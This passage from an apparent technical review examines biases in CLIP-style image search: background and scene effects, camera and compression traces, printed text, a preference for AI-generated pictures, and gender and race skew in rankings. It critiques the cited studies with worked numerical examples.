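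To check whether the hard backgrounds were rare in web data, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion image-text pairs, for the animals' names and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. But Arctic foxes appeared on snow 23 times and on grass 26 times. A shortage of grass in the training pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the 41-point drop, and the foxes' change of coat is a simpler explanation.

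A more direct check is to remove the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used segmentation software to cut out the animals, put them on plain grey and cropped the pictures around them. If the background caused the whole gap between the groups, the gap should have disappeared. It shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and stayed at about 10 for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp.

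Rubinstein and colleagues kept the cut-out region that gave the animal's true name the highest probability. This rule could select typical background instead of the animal, but it seems to have done so rarely, since it picked the wrong region for only 5 of 100 pictures that they checked in another dataset. A rule that did not use the true name left a similar gap of 8.8 points. A more serious problem is that cropping enlarges the animal, which itself helps CLIP, so some of the reduction in the gap may come from size. Even if all of the reduction came from the background, more than half of the gap for OpenAI's model would have another cause.

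With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also receives the outline of an object as input, the gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2. This result is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still processes the background.

### Assigning blame by masking

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, went further and tried to find the cause of each error. Their method, cluster-based concept importance, measures how much each region of a picture contributes to its score with a text:

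1. A clustering algorithm sorts the picture's patches into seven groups with similar embeddings, which might correspond to the fur, the sky and the grass.
2. For one group at a time, the method blocks the attention from the class token to the patches in that group.
3. It records the drop in cosine similarity, Δsₖ = s − sₖ, where s is the original score and sₖ is the score with group k blocked.
4. It divides each drop by the sum of all the drops and displays the results as a heat map.

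When CLIP names an object wrongly, the heat map shows which regions supported the name it chose. Separate software outlines the foreground objects, and the method attributes the error to the foreground or the background according to their overlap with the heat map. If the error comes from the foreground, the method uses GPT-4o to check whether the chosen and true names refer to things that look alike. If they do, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah.

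A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attributed only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background. They classed 60.4% of the errors in CounterAnimal as fine-grained confusions.

These percentages must be shares of the errors, since 60.4% is higher than the error rate in either group. As a share of all photographs, background errors rise from 2.0% in the easy group to 3.4% in the hard group. That is a large relative increase, but it accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

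The heat maps seem to find regions that matter. When Agarwal and colleagues gradually replaced the highlighted parts of COCO photographs with noise, retrieval failed much sooner than when they replaced regions chosen by other methods. The area under the Recall@5 curve was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the next best method, where a lower number means recall fell faster.

But a region can contribute little to a score and still decide which name wins. Imagine a polar bear on grass, with these contributions to its scores:

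| Name | From the bear | From the grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown bear" | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| "polar bear" | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The bear accounts for almost all of the winning score, so the heat map highlights the bear. The two animals look alike, so the method classifies the error as a fine-grained confusion. Yet without the grass, "polar bear" would win, 0.25 to 0.24. To find the cause of the error, the method would have to measure what contributes to the difference between the two names' scores, rather than to the winning score alone.

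The masking may also leave some of the background's influence in place. *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention in every layer, but its supplement describes blocking it only in the last one. If the supplement is right, the patches that show the bear may already carry information about the grass from earlier layers.

The overlap measure divides the area two regions share by the area they cover together. It favors the smaller region, which adds another source of error. Suppose an object fills 20% of a picture and the heat map highlights 16%, of which 6% lies on the object and 10% on the background. The overlap is 6 / 30 = 20% with the object and 10 / 86 = 12% with the background, so the method would identify the object as the cause. This cannot explain the low figures for CounterAnimal, where the animals usually fill most of the picture, but it may matter in pictures with small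 objects.

### Changing only the background

Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, COVAR, gives stronger evidence of scene bias than their analysis of CounterAnimal. They started with 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object from ImageNet and used the image-editing model Emu2 to place every object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 pictures.

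CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these pictures than on the originals. It fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (a river bird). Many of the combinations are far less likely than a polar bear on grass, so the average reflects a harsher test than an ordinary collection of photographs would be.

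Some of the loss may come from the editing itself, which can blur fine texture, alter edges, or leave the object's lighting mismatched with the new scene. When Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people to rate how well the edits preserved the main object, the average was 4.86 out of 5. This makes gross damage unlikely, but people may not notice changes that affect an encoder. A better control would be to have Emu2 redraw each object's original type of background, so that any loss would come from editing alone. The classes that lost almost nothing show that editing does not lower accuracy for every class, although it may harm a thin-legged lizard more than a warplane.

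The results also cast doubt on the masking method, which attributed 15.6% of the errors in the edited pictures to the background. CLIP got 47.8% of these pictures wrong, so the errors attributed to the background affected about 7.5% of the edited pictures. This is far less than the 23.78 points by which the edits lowered accuracy. The method classed 43.7% of the errors as fine-grained confusions, or about 21% of the edited pictures. Before editing, the figure was about 11%, if the original photographs had the same proportion of such errors as ImageNet as a whole. The new backgrounds, or the editing, therefore seem to have caused many of the errors that the method counts as fine-grained confusions.

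The wrong answers often matched the setting. The most frequent answers for pictures with a railway track were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", and in one example CLIP mistook a small African elephant on a track for a freight car. CLIP often answered "Arabian camel" for pictures with a desert and "bullfrog" for those with a swamp. Some of these answers were right, because locomotives, camels and bullfrogs were among the 33 kinds of object, but each object appeared equally often in every setting.

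Newer models were more accurate on the edited pictures, but not always less dependent on the background. SigLIP 2 with a ViT-SO/14 encoder recognised 63.3% of the objects, and OpenAI's ViT-B/16 recognised 52.2%. The method attributed 25.3% of SigLIP 2's errors to the background, or about 9% of all pictures. Given the method's weaknesses, small differences between models mean little, but the result does not suggest that scene bias has disappeared.

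### Splitting the score into object and scene

Peng and colleagues propose a way to describe the background's contribution more exactly. They write the embedding f(i) of a picture as a sum:

f(i) = e(x) + e(z) + r(x, z) + η

The first two terms are the average effects of object x and scene z. The interaction, r(x, z), is what the two contribute only in combination, and η is whatever remains. Since the similarity score is a dot product, it splits in the same way for a query with text embedding t:

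S = e(x) · t + e(z) · t + r(x, z) · t + η · t

Here is an invented case for the query "a polar bear", with η set to zero.

| Picture | Object | Scene | Interaction | Score | Score without the scene term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear on snow | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| White dog on snow | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Polar bear on grass | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Brown bear on grass | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

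The dog on snow outranks the polar bear on grass, although the encoder scores the bear higher as an object. Subtracting the scene term moves both polar bears to the top. The bear on snow still leads because of the interaction between object and scene. Peng and colleagues keep this interaction on purpose, since familiar combinations can help a model recognise an object. Even a perfect correction of this kind would therefore leave some preference for the usual setting.

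*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) gives the additive description some support. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 scenes by pasting COCO objects onto unrelated backgrounds. They added the embedding of the object alone to that of the background alone and compared the sum with the embedding of the whole scene. The cosine similarity averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, both with ViT-B/16 encoders, and 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels.

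These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the embeddings of unrelated pictures are also fairly similar. If any two pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.6, a third, unrelated picture would score 1.2 / √3.2 = 0.67 against the sum of the first two. Zaazou and Thomas also averaged the embeddings of one object over many backgrounds. As they added backgrounds, the average became more similar to the object's name and less similar to the names of scenes, as the additive description predicts.

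Embeddings of ordinary photographs are harder to split into object and scene terms than embeddings of images made by pasting an object onto a background. If most photographs of polar bears show snow, their average embedding also partly encodes snow. Subtracting the scene term does not remove this part of the scene's influence, because it is in the object term.

### What the correction achieved

Peng and colleagues estimate the terms from a single picture without training the model again. They break the embedding down into contributions from individual patches and compare each patch with the names of the possible objects. Patches that match none of the names well count as background, and their weighted average gives an estimated background embedding, C(z). The corrected score is

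S(picture) − λ × S(C(z))

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the polar bear example, any λ above 0.25 moves the bear on grass ahead of the dog. A second step mixes the estimated object embedding with many other scenes and averages the corrected scores, which simulates moving the object elsewhere. The scenes can come from a collection of photographs, from other pictures in the same batch, or from written descriptions.

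Peng and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, in which land birds and water birds appear on land or water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird type and background.

| Method, with ViT-B/16 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.2% | 50.9% |
| Corrected, scenes from photographs | 86.4% | 70.9% |
| Corrected, scenes from the same batch | 85.4% | 82.7% |
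| Corrected, scenes from descriptions | 89.5% | 67.1% |

The version with the highest average accuracy did not have the highest accuracy on the worst group. On UrbanCars, which pairs city and country cars with matching or mismatched backgrounds, the version with written descriptions raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 37.2% to 48.0% and on matching ones from 82.0% to 89.6%. But it still mislabeled most cars on mismatched backgrounds. The choice of scenes also matters. When Peng and colleagues replaced them with random vectors on Waterbirds, the average accuracy of ViT-B/16 fell to 59.9%, well below that of uncorrected CLIP.

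An image search operator could subtract the background once per image and store the result, because S is a dot product and the corrected score equals t · (f(i) − λC(z)). However, the method needs a list of object names to decide which patches are background, and the operator does not know what users will search for. The subtraction would also remove the evidence needed for a search such as "a snowy field".

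### From naming an animal to finding one

Like the test with half-truths, most of these experiments ask CLIP to choose between texts for one picture, whereas a search ranks many pictures for one text. The same scores can produce a problem in one task and none in the other, as two imaginary models show with pictures of polar bears:

| Setting | Model A, "polar bear" | Model A, "brown bear" | Model B, "polar bear" | Model B, "brown bear" |
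|---|---|---|---|---|
| On snow | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| On grass | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Model A classifies every polar bear correctly, so a classification test shows no scene bias. But in a search for "polar bear", it ranks every bear on snow above every bear on grass, which matters when a program has to choose one image. Model B misclassifies the polar bears on grass, but it gives bears in both settings the same score for "polar bear", so the background doesn't affect their ranking in that search. However, a search for "brown bear" with Model B would return polar bears on grass.

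A drop of 15 or 24 points in accuracy therefore cannot be converted into a number of places lost in a ranking. But the classification results do show that information about the scene reaches the final embedding and can outweigh the difference between two similar animals. Since a search engine uses the same embedding, the scene can also affect its rankings, but how much depends on the query and the other pictures in the pool.

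*From What to How* (2025) compares pictures for a single name, which is closer to what a search does. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the named object scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. Misleading visual associations affected CLIP less than they affected linear classifiers, and they affected larger CLIP models less than smaller ones. CounterAnimal also found that larger CLIP models did better, but the two studies disagree on how CLIP compares with conventional classifiers, which may again depend on how the researchers chose the pictures. Many of the misleading pictures came from a search for CLIP's own failures, so the scores measure how well CLIP does on known difficult cases, not how often such cases would come up in ordinary queries.

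## Do camera settings, written words or AI generation change a picture's rank?

Two photographs of the same bicycle, taken from the same spot, can get different embeddings because one came from a phone and the other from an older digital camera. Cameras and websites also compress, sharpen and resize pictures, which leaves small traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested whether such traces affect an image's embedding and whether they change which pictures get similar embeddings.

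### Reading the camera from an embedding

Ramos and colleagues tested 47 image encoders without training them further. About half were CLIP-type models, and the others had learned from category labels or from pictures alone.

To test for traces of processing, researchers gave each ImageNet training photograph a random setting from six levels of JPEG compression, three of sharpening or three sizes. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and all six levels were mild enough to be in ordinary use. A linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, then predicted the setting. With the best CLIP-type encoders, it was right more than 80% of the time for each kind of processing, compared with 17% by guessing for compression and 33% for the other two.

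Nobody can change which camera took a photograph, so for the camera test Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera records. People photograph different things with phones than with professional cameras, and a classifier could guess the camera from the subject, so the researchers covered the central 90% of each picture. With only the border visible, the encoders could hardly recognise ImageNet's objects. With most CLIP-type encoders, a classifier could still tell phones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. SigLIP's embeddings revealed less about the camera. The mask doesn't remove every clue from the subject, since the border may still show, for example, whether a picture was taken indoors.

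### When a trace counts as similarity

Ramos and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to search. For each Flickr photograph, this time unmasked, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, phone or non-phone.

| Encoder | Training | Neighbours from the same type of camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captions | 70.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 58.6% |
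| DINO ResNet-50 | Pictures alone | 58.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Category labels | 56.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Pictures alone | 54.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | Category labels | 52.8% |

Differences in subject probably explain some of these figures. They are less likely to explain the 16-point gap between CLIP and DINOv2, because both models processed the same photographs.

In a more controlled test, the encoder had to find pictures of the same category as a test photograph, while Ramos and colleagues varied which pictures shared its processing. Figures for one photograph, with a CLIP-type model that was among the most sensitive to compression, illustrate the effect:

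| Compression of the candidates | Correct pictures among the ten nearest |
|---|---|
| All the same as the test photograph | 4 |
| Only the correct category has the same compression | 8 |
| Only the wrong categories have the same compression | 2 |

The last two arrangements are extreme. Giving each candidate a random setting is closer to an ordinary collection, and accuracy was then usually only slightly lower than in the first arrangement. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

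To hold the subject constant, Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent phone and once with an older digital camera. One photograph of each pair served as the query, and the encoder had to find the other. An encoder's Recall@1 could fall from close to 100% to below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. The drop was largest for CLIP-type encoders.

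These tests all use a picture as the query, which gives the trace more influence than it would have in a search by text. Suppose one number in each embedding depends only on the camera, with 0.2 for phones and −0.2 for older cameras. It adds 0.04 to the dot product of two pictures' embeddings if both pictures come from phones, and subtracts 0.04 if only one does. If the query is a phone picture, a correct match taken with an older camera might score 0.80 for content but 0.76 in total. A phone picture of a similar scene that scores 0.74 for content would get 0.78 in total and rank first.

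A text query's embedding has a value in the position that records camera traces, even though no camera produced the text. If that value is 0, the trace doesn't affect a picture's score. If it is 0.1, the score of every phone picture rises by 0.02 and the score of every picture from an older camera falls by 0.02. Camera traces can therefore affect a text search directly if training has linked them to words.

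### Football and long lenses

Such links are possible because photographers use different equipment for different subjects. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million pictures from a LAION dataset that still had their camera records, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths, which magnify distant players, than those with captions about plots of land. Exposure times differed between photographs with captions about birds and those with captions about kitchens. An encoder that detects traces of a long lens can use them to match a photograph to a football caption, just as it can use snow to match one to a caption about polar bears.

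To test whether these links cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million pairs and trained a ResNet-50 on each with CLIP's loss. In one set, they strengthened the association between topics and camera settings by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings. In another, they weakened it by giving each combination an equal number of pictures from every topic. Training on the strong association consistently increased the camera's effect on picture search, and training on the weak one tended to reduce it. The model trained on the weak association also recognised objects best.

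In a more controlled experiment on ImageNet, the researchers assigned each category its own JPEG setting and varied how many of its pictures received it. The stronger the association between category and setting, the more compression interfered with recognition. The model also became better at predicting resizing, camera maker and aperture, although the researchers had altered only the compression. The model seems to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general, which would make it hard to remove one trace at a time.

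Neither study measured the effect on results for written queries. The LAION results make it plausible that a search for "football" slightly favors pictures taken with a long lens over equally suitable phone pictures, but the size of any preference is unknown.

### Blurring the traces away

Ramos and colleagues had first suspected a different cause, CLIP's limited use of augmentation, which means making random changes to the training pictures. Encoders that learn from pictures alone usually train on heavily altered versions, with shifted colors or added blur, and these changes destroy many of the traces.

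In the supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP model on about 15 million pairs with and without random color changes, conversion to grey and blurring. With the altered pictures, the model encoded much less about compression, sharpening and resizing, and these affected recognition much less. Traces of the camera also weakened, but less consistently. SigLIP doesn't fit the explanation, because it encodes less of this information than most CLIP-type models even though it was trained without heavy augmentation.

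The two causes can both apply, since an encoder can learn to use traces that are associated with subjects, and augmentation makes those traces harder to detect. Stojnić and colleagues later tested the same changes on a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet's labels. They also tried a correction after training, adding a layer that learns to hide the JPEG setting from a classifier. The table shows how much accuracy depended on whether the correct or the wrong pictures shared the query's trace.

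| Training | Effect of compression | Effect of resizing | Effect of camera type | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7 points | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Stronger augmentation | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Extra layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Augmentation may harm text search more than the small loss of accuracy suggests. ImageNet's categories seldom depend on color, but a caption about a red bicycle becomes false when augmentation turns the picture grey. Training on many such pairs would teach the encoder to ignore color words, which later queries may contain.

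### Words in the picture

A shop sign reading "BICYCLES" can raise a picture's score for "a bicycle" even if no bicycle is visible. Contrastive training rewards the encoder for recognizing printed words, because the captions of book covers, packages and posters often repeat them. In Li and colleagues' work on mixed collections, CLIP's results on screenshots showed that it can read text well enough to search documents.

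*From What to How* traces the effect of written words inside the model. Its method splits CLIP's final image representation into components, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. One responds to the letter O and the digit 0, others to watermarks or car logos. The contribution of component j to a picture's similarity score is the amount that the score would fall without it:

Rⱼ = score − score with aⱼ set to 0 ≈ aⱼ × (∂score / ∂aⱼ)

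Here aⱼ is how strongly the component responds to the picture. The derivative on the right estimates the change without a separate calculation for each component.

The method then finds pictures that score high for a category name but don't belong to that category, and checks whether any component adds far more to the score than it does for pictures that do belong. In an invented example, a component for lettering normally adds 0.01 to the score for "bicycle", with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the picture of the shop sign it adds 0.07, which is six standard deviations above the average. The method flags anything above three, and the researchers then inspected the flagged components by hand.

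Of the 232 sets of misleading pictures found, 21 involved visible writing. Far more came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". Writing may cause a larger share of the errors in ordinary searches, since ImageNet's pictures were not collected for the writing in them.

A classifier trained on the same image embeddings was better than CLIP's text queries at separating the named objects from pictures with misleading writing. The image embeddings therefore contain information that distinguishes the two, but the text embedding of a bare name is close to both. Adding a fuller description and phrases such as "an image of" to the query raised the AUROC for separating correct pictures from misleading ones by 0.117, with a standard error of 0.033. *From What to How* suggests that a few printed letters matter less when the query contains many more letters.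 The bias should be strongest for queries of one or two words, which are common.

Matching a query to words in a picture helps when the query is "a bicycle shop", because the shop's sign is good evidence that the picture fits. It becomes a bias when someone searching for an object gets a picture of its written name instead.

### Generated pictures against photographs in 2023

AI-generated pictures have no camera, but they too can have features that an encoder detects and people do not. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, asked whether search models rank them above photographs of similar content. They built their test from Flickr30K and COCO:

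1. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions of each photograph into one fuller description.
2. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, made several pictures from the description.
3. A CLIP model trained on LAION selected the one closest to the original photograph.

The last step raised the average cosine similarity between the generated picture and the photograph from 0.53 to 0.65. Five people then judged which of the two fitted a caption better. For Flickr30K, they chose the photograph in 46% of cases and the generated picture in 14%, and rated the two equal in the rest. The results for COCO were almost the same.

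Xu and colleagues put both versions of every picture into one pool and searched it with the original captions. The table shows how often each version of the correct picture came first.

| Model | Flickr30K, photograph | Flickr30K, generated | COCO, photograph | COCO, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% | 19.3% | 22.1% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% |
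| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% | 20.5% | 44.1% |
| BEiT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 34.6% |

NAAF and ViLT process the picture and the query together, and the other four are dual encoders. Xu and colleagues did not test CLIP as a search model.

The preference for generated pictures was moderate in most models. When ALIGN ranked either version of the correct picture first, it was the generated one 54% of the time on Flickr30K and 53% on COCO. FLAVA's preference was much stronger and isn't representative of the other models. BEiT-3 was almost evenly split, whereas human judges preferred the photograph more than three times as often as the generated picture.

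### Why the generated pictures scored higher

Xu and colleagues attribute the preference to invisible information that generated pictures have in common, perhaps something like a watermark. Their evidence comes from a version of VSE that they trained to remove the bias. For each caption, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the generated picture scored higher than the photograph:

Δs = s(caption, generated picture) − s(caption, photograph)

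When training included half of these cases, the preference nearly disappeared and search among photographs alone improved. When training included all of them, the model strongly favored photographs.

They then subtracted each generated picture's old embedding from its new one. These differences clustered together even when the pictures had very different subjects, so training had shifted all the embeddings in a similar way. Subtracting this shift from the photographs' embeddings in the original model made the photographs rank first more often than the generated pictures.

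The clustering suggests that the encoder can detect a property that generated pictures share. The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty had trained the model to move generated pictures away from their captions. The reverse shift should therefore move any picture towards its caption, whether or not an invisible signal caused the original preference.

A simpler explanation is that generated pictures contain less that the caption does not mention. Stable Diffusion worked from a summary of the same captions that later served as queries, while the photographs also showed whatever happened to be in front of the camera. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that CLIP penalises such extra detail, and approximates its score as

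CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × (I(v; t) + I(v|t)))

I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v; t) is the amount that the picture and text share, and I(v|t) is the amount found only in the picture. Suppose a caption contains 4 units of information, and a generated picture and a photograph both show all of it. The generated picture, with 5 further units, would score 4 / √(4 × 9) = 0.67, and the photograph, with 12 further units, would score 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.50. The formula is a theoretical approximation, but it fits the observation that CLIP's scores tend to fall as a picture gains objects.

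*TokenSwap* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tests language models on questions in which pictures replace some of the words. Accuracy averaged 4.6% higher with generated pictures than with pictures CLIP had found on the web. *TokenSwap* attributes the difference to distracting details in the web pictures.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the generated pictures were easier to find. Searching only generated pictures was generally no more successful than searching only photographs. However, this check cannot detect an advantage that all generated pictures share, because such an advantage affects their rank only when generated pictures and photographs are searched together.

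File traces are another possible explanation, since Xu and colleagues do not describe matching the photographs and generated pictures in size and compression. Generators may also imitate these traces. When Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion pictures that all had the same JPEG settings, the networks still became about as sensitive to compression as those trained on photographs. They also found that networks more sensitive to file traces were better at detecting generated pictures.

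A picture's type can also affect its rank. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) examines a score that uses text embeddings to separate generated pictures from real ones. Paintings, illustrations, screenshots, document pages and other kinds of pictures scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs, although none of them came from a generator. If a generated picture looks like an illustration, its style can therefore change its score for some queries. To isolate the effect of AI generation, a test would have to match the pictures in style, detail and file format as well as in subject.

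### The feedback loop and later evidence

Xu and colleagues warned that the preference for generated pictures could reinforce itself. If search engines rank these pictures higher, more people will see and reuse them, and more of them will enter the training data of later search models. To test the effect of such data, they trained VSE on versions of Flickr30K with a growing share of generated pictures, keeping the total number constant. The preference grew with the share of generated pictures, and the model became worse at finding photographs.

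This supports one link in the loop. Models tend to do better on the kind of picture they trained on, so the result can be explained without a special signal in generated pictures. The other link, that higher-ranked pictures make up a larger share of future training data, remained an assumption. It also depends on how developers choose their data. A developer who keeps only web pairs with high CLIP scores, as LAION did, could favor generated pictures regardless of what search users do, while one who balances the data by words would not do so directly.

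*Generative Ghost* (2025) later extended the finding to video. It reports that a search model ranked AI-generated videos near the top, and that this bias grew with their share of the training data. It also found that additional information from the video generator contributed to the bias.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines whether text search models rank text written by language models above human-written text. Models that had not been trained on labelled search data ranked machine-written text higher in some collections and human-written text higher in others. Training on a standard set of search queries shifted the rankings towards machine-written text, and training on machine-written documents produced a strong bias towards it.

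The 2023 figures for still pictures come from a single generator and from search models that are several years old. If those models favored generated pictures for their simplicity, the advantage might be weaker with newer generators, which can produce more realistic detail. If familiarity was the cause, the advantage might be stronger in newer encoders, because they have trained on a web that contains far more generated pictures. The preference also varies between models, as BEiT-3's nearly even split showed, so ALIGN's result is not a safe estimate for SigLIP 2 or Gemini Embedding 2.

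## Which people and places are ranked higher or left out?

A search for "a doctor" does not ask for a man or a woman. If a model still gives systematically higher scores to pictures of men, it has a visual bias of the same kind as a preference for daylight. Researchers usually measure the result as skew, which compares a group's share of the top results with a desired share. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) defined the measure for LinkedIn's search for job candidates:

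Skew@K(g) = ln(share of group g in the first K results / desired share of g)

Suppose half of the pictures in a pool show men and half show women, and 80 of the first 100 results show men. If the target is equal shares, the skew is ln(0.80 / 0.50) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.20 / 0.50) = −0.92 for women. A skew of 0 means that a group has exactly its target share.

MaxSkew is the highest skew of any group, here 0.47, and MinSkew is the lowest, −0.92. Some researchers report the largest skew regardless of sign, which would be 0.92 for the same 100 pictures. Published skews are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula, the same K and the same desired shares. The group labels are also approximate, because annotators or software usually assign them from a person's appearance, often with only two genders.

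### Skew in the pool and skew from the ranking

If 70% of the pool shows men, even a random ranking would return about 70 men in the first 100. When the actual result is 80, the skew against equal shares splits into two parts:

ln(0.80 / 0.50) = ln(0.80 / 0.70) + ln(0.70 / 0.50)

0.47 = 0.13 + 0.34

The ranking contributes 0.13 to the skew, and the pool of images being searched contributes 0.34. A search result can be misleading if the pool's composition is unknown. *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that CLIP returned an average of 6.4 pictures of men in its top ten for queries that mentioned no gender. If half the pool showed men, that would be a skew of 0.25 towards men. For the COCO photographs the paper uses, 71% of which show men, it would be a skew of −0.11, slightly against men.

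To separate the two sources, Lazzaro and colleagues built pools of 3,000 COCO photographs in which 30%, 50% or 70% showed men. They searched each pool with 250 captions of photographs of men and 250 of women, and counted how many of the first five results matched the gender in the captioned photograph. The table gives the difference in results between the two sets of captions for a CLIP ViT-B/16.

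| Men in the pool | Gap in matching gender | Group with more matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.6 points | Women |
| 50% | 3.7 points | Women |
| 70% | 15.1 points | Men |

Lazzaro and colleagues conclude from the uneven gaps that models respond more strongly to a majority of women than to a majority of men. A simpler reading is that the model favors women by about 4 points in every pool, and an uneven pool adds about 19 points toward whichever gender is in the majority. That would give gaps of 23 and 15 points, very close to the measured ones. In this test, the pool's gender balance affected the gap far more than the model's preference for women did, even though many of the captions named the person's gender.

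However, a balanced pool does not remove every difference. In a similar test with equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, the matching gap was only 2.7 points, but CLIP ranked the correct photograph first about 10 points more often when it showed a light-skinned person. A search can therefore return both groups in equal numbers and still work less well for one of them.

### Does a larger encoder reduce the bias?

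In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which has the same training objective but was trained on LAION's public data. They tested a smaller encoder (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14) from each family on two datasets. FairFace has about 11,000 cropped portraits balanced by race and gender, and PATA has about 5,000 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories.

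One test asked how often each model matched a person to a crime-related description. Al Sahili and colleagues call their measure "Max Skew", but it has nothing to do with the top results of a search. It is the relative difference between two groups' rates. If a model gives 12% of one group and 8% of another a crime label, the score is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.50. These are the scores for gender:

| Model and training data | Pictures | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
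|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | FairFace | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | PATA | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | FairFace | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | PATA | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | FairFace | 1.07 | 2.65 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | PATA | 1.98 | 1.24 |

The gender gap was much smaller with the larger encoder in CLIP, but usually bigger with the larger encoder in OpenCLIP. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs widened the gap in three of the four comparisons.

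The relative measure exaggerates the contrast, because a ratio can become very large when a label is rare. On FairFace, the larger CLIP wrongly gave a crime label to 13% of all portraits, about four times the 3% for the larger OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION-400M. If the score depends on the crime label alone, these figures imply rates of roughly 12% and 14% for the two genders in CLIP, and 1.4% and 4.6% in OpenCLIP, a gap of about 3 percentage points in each model. With the smaller encoders, the gap was about 6 points in CLIP and 2 in OpenCLIP, so it still shrinks with encoder size in CLIP and grows in OpenCLIP.

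CLIP's improvement also comes almost entirely from the crime test. With the larger encoder, its gender gap on FairFace rose from 0.04 to 0.15 for unflattering adjectives about warmth, and from 0.15 to 0.20 for adjectives about competence and assertiveness.

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than its quantity or the model's size. Their figures support a weaker claim, that the effect of size depends on the model family. At 400 million pairs, models trained on LAION's data had a larger gender gap than those trained on OpenAI's in three of four comparisons. The exception was the smaller encoder on FairFace, where the gap was smaller. The larger encoders also received images at a higher resolution, 336 pixels instead of 224, so differences between the larger and smaller encoders may not be due to size alone.

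### The people in LAION-400M

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but LAION-400M is public, so researchers can compare what it contains with what a model learns from it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used detection software to find people in the dataset's pictures and discarded very small figures, which left about 200 million people in 108 million pictures. They had three multimodal language models label samples by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity, then trained classifiers on the labels the models agreed on to label the rest.

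About 42% of the figures were men and 35% were women; the rest were mixed groups or unclear. White people made up 28% of the figures, about four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the figures. When two people checked a sample of 648 pictures, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the classifiers.

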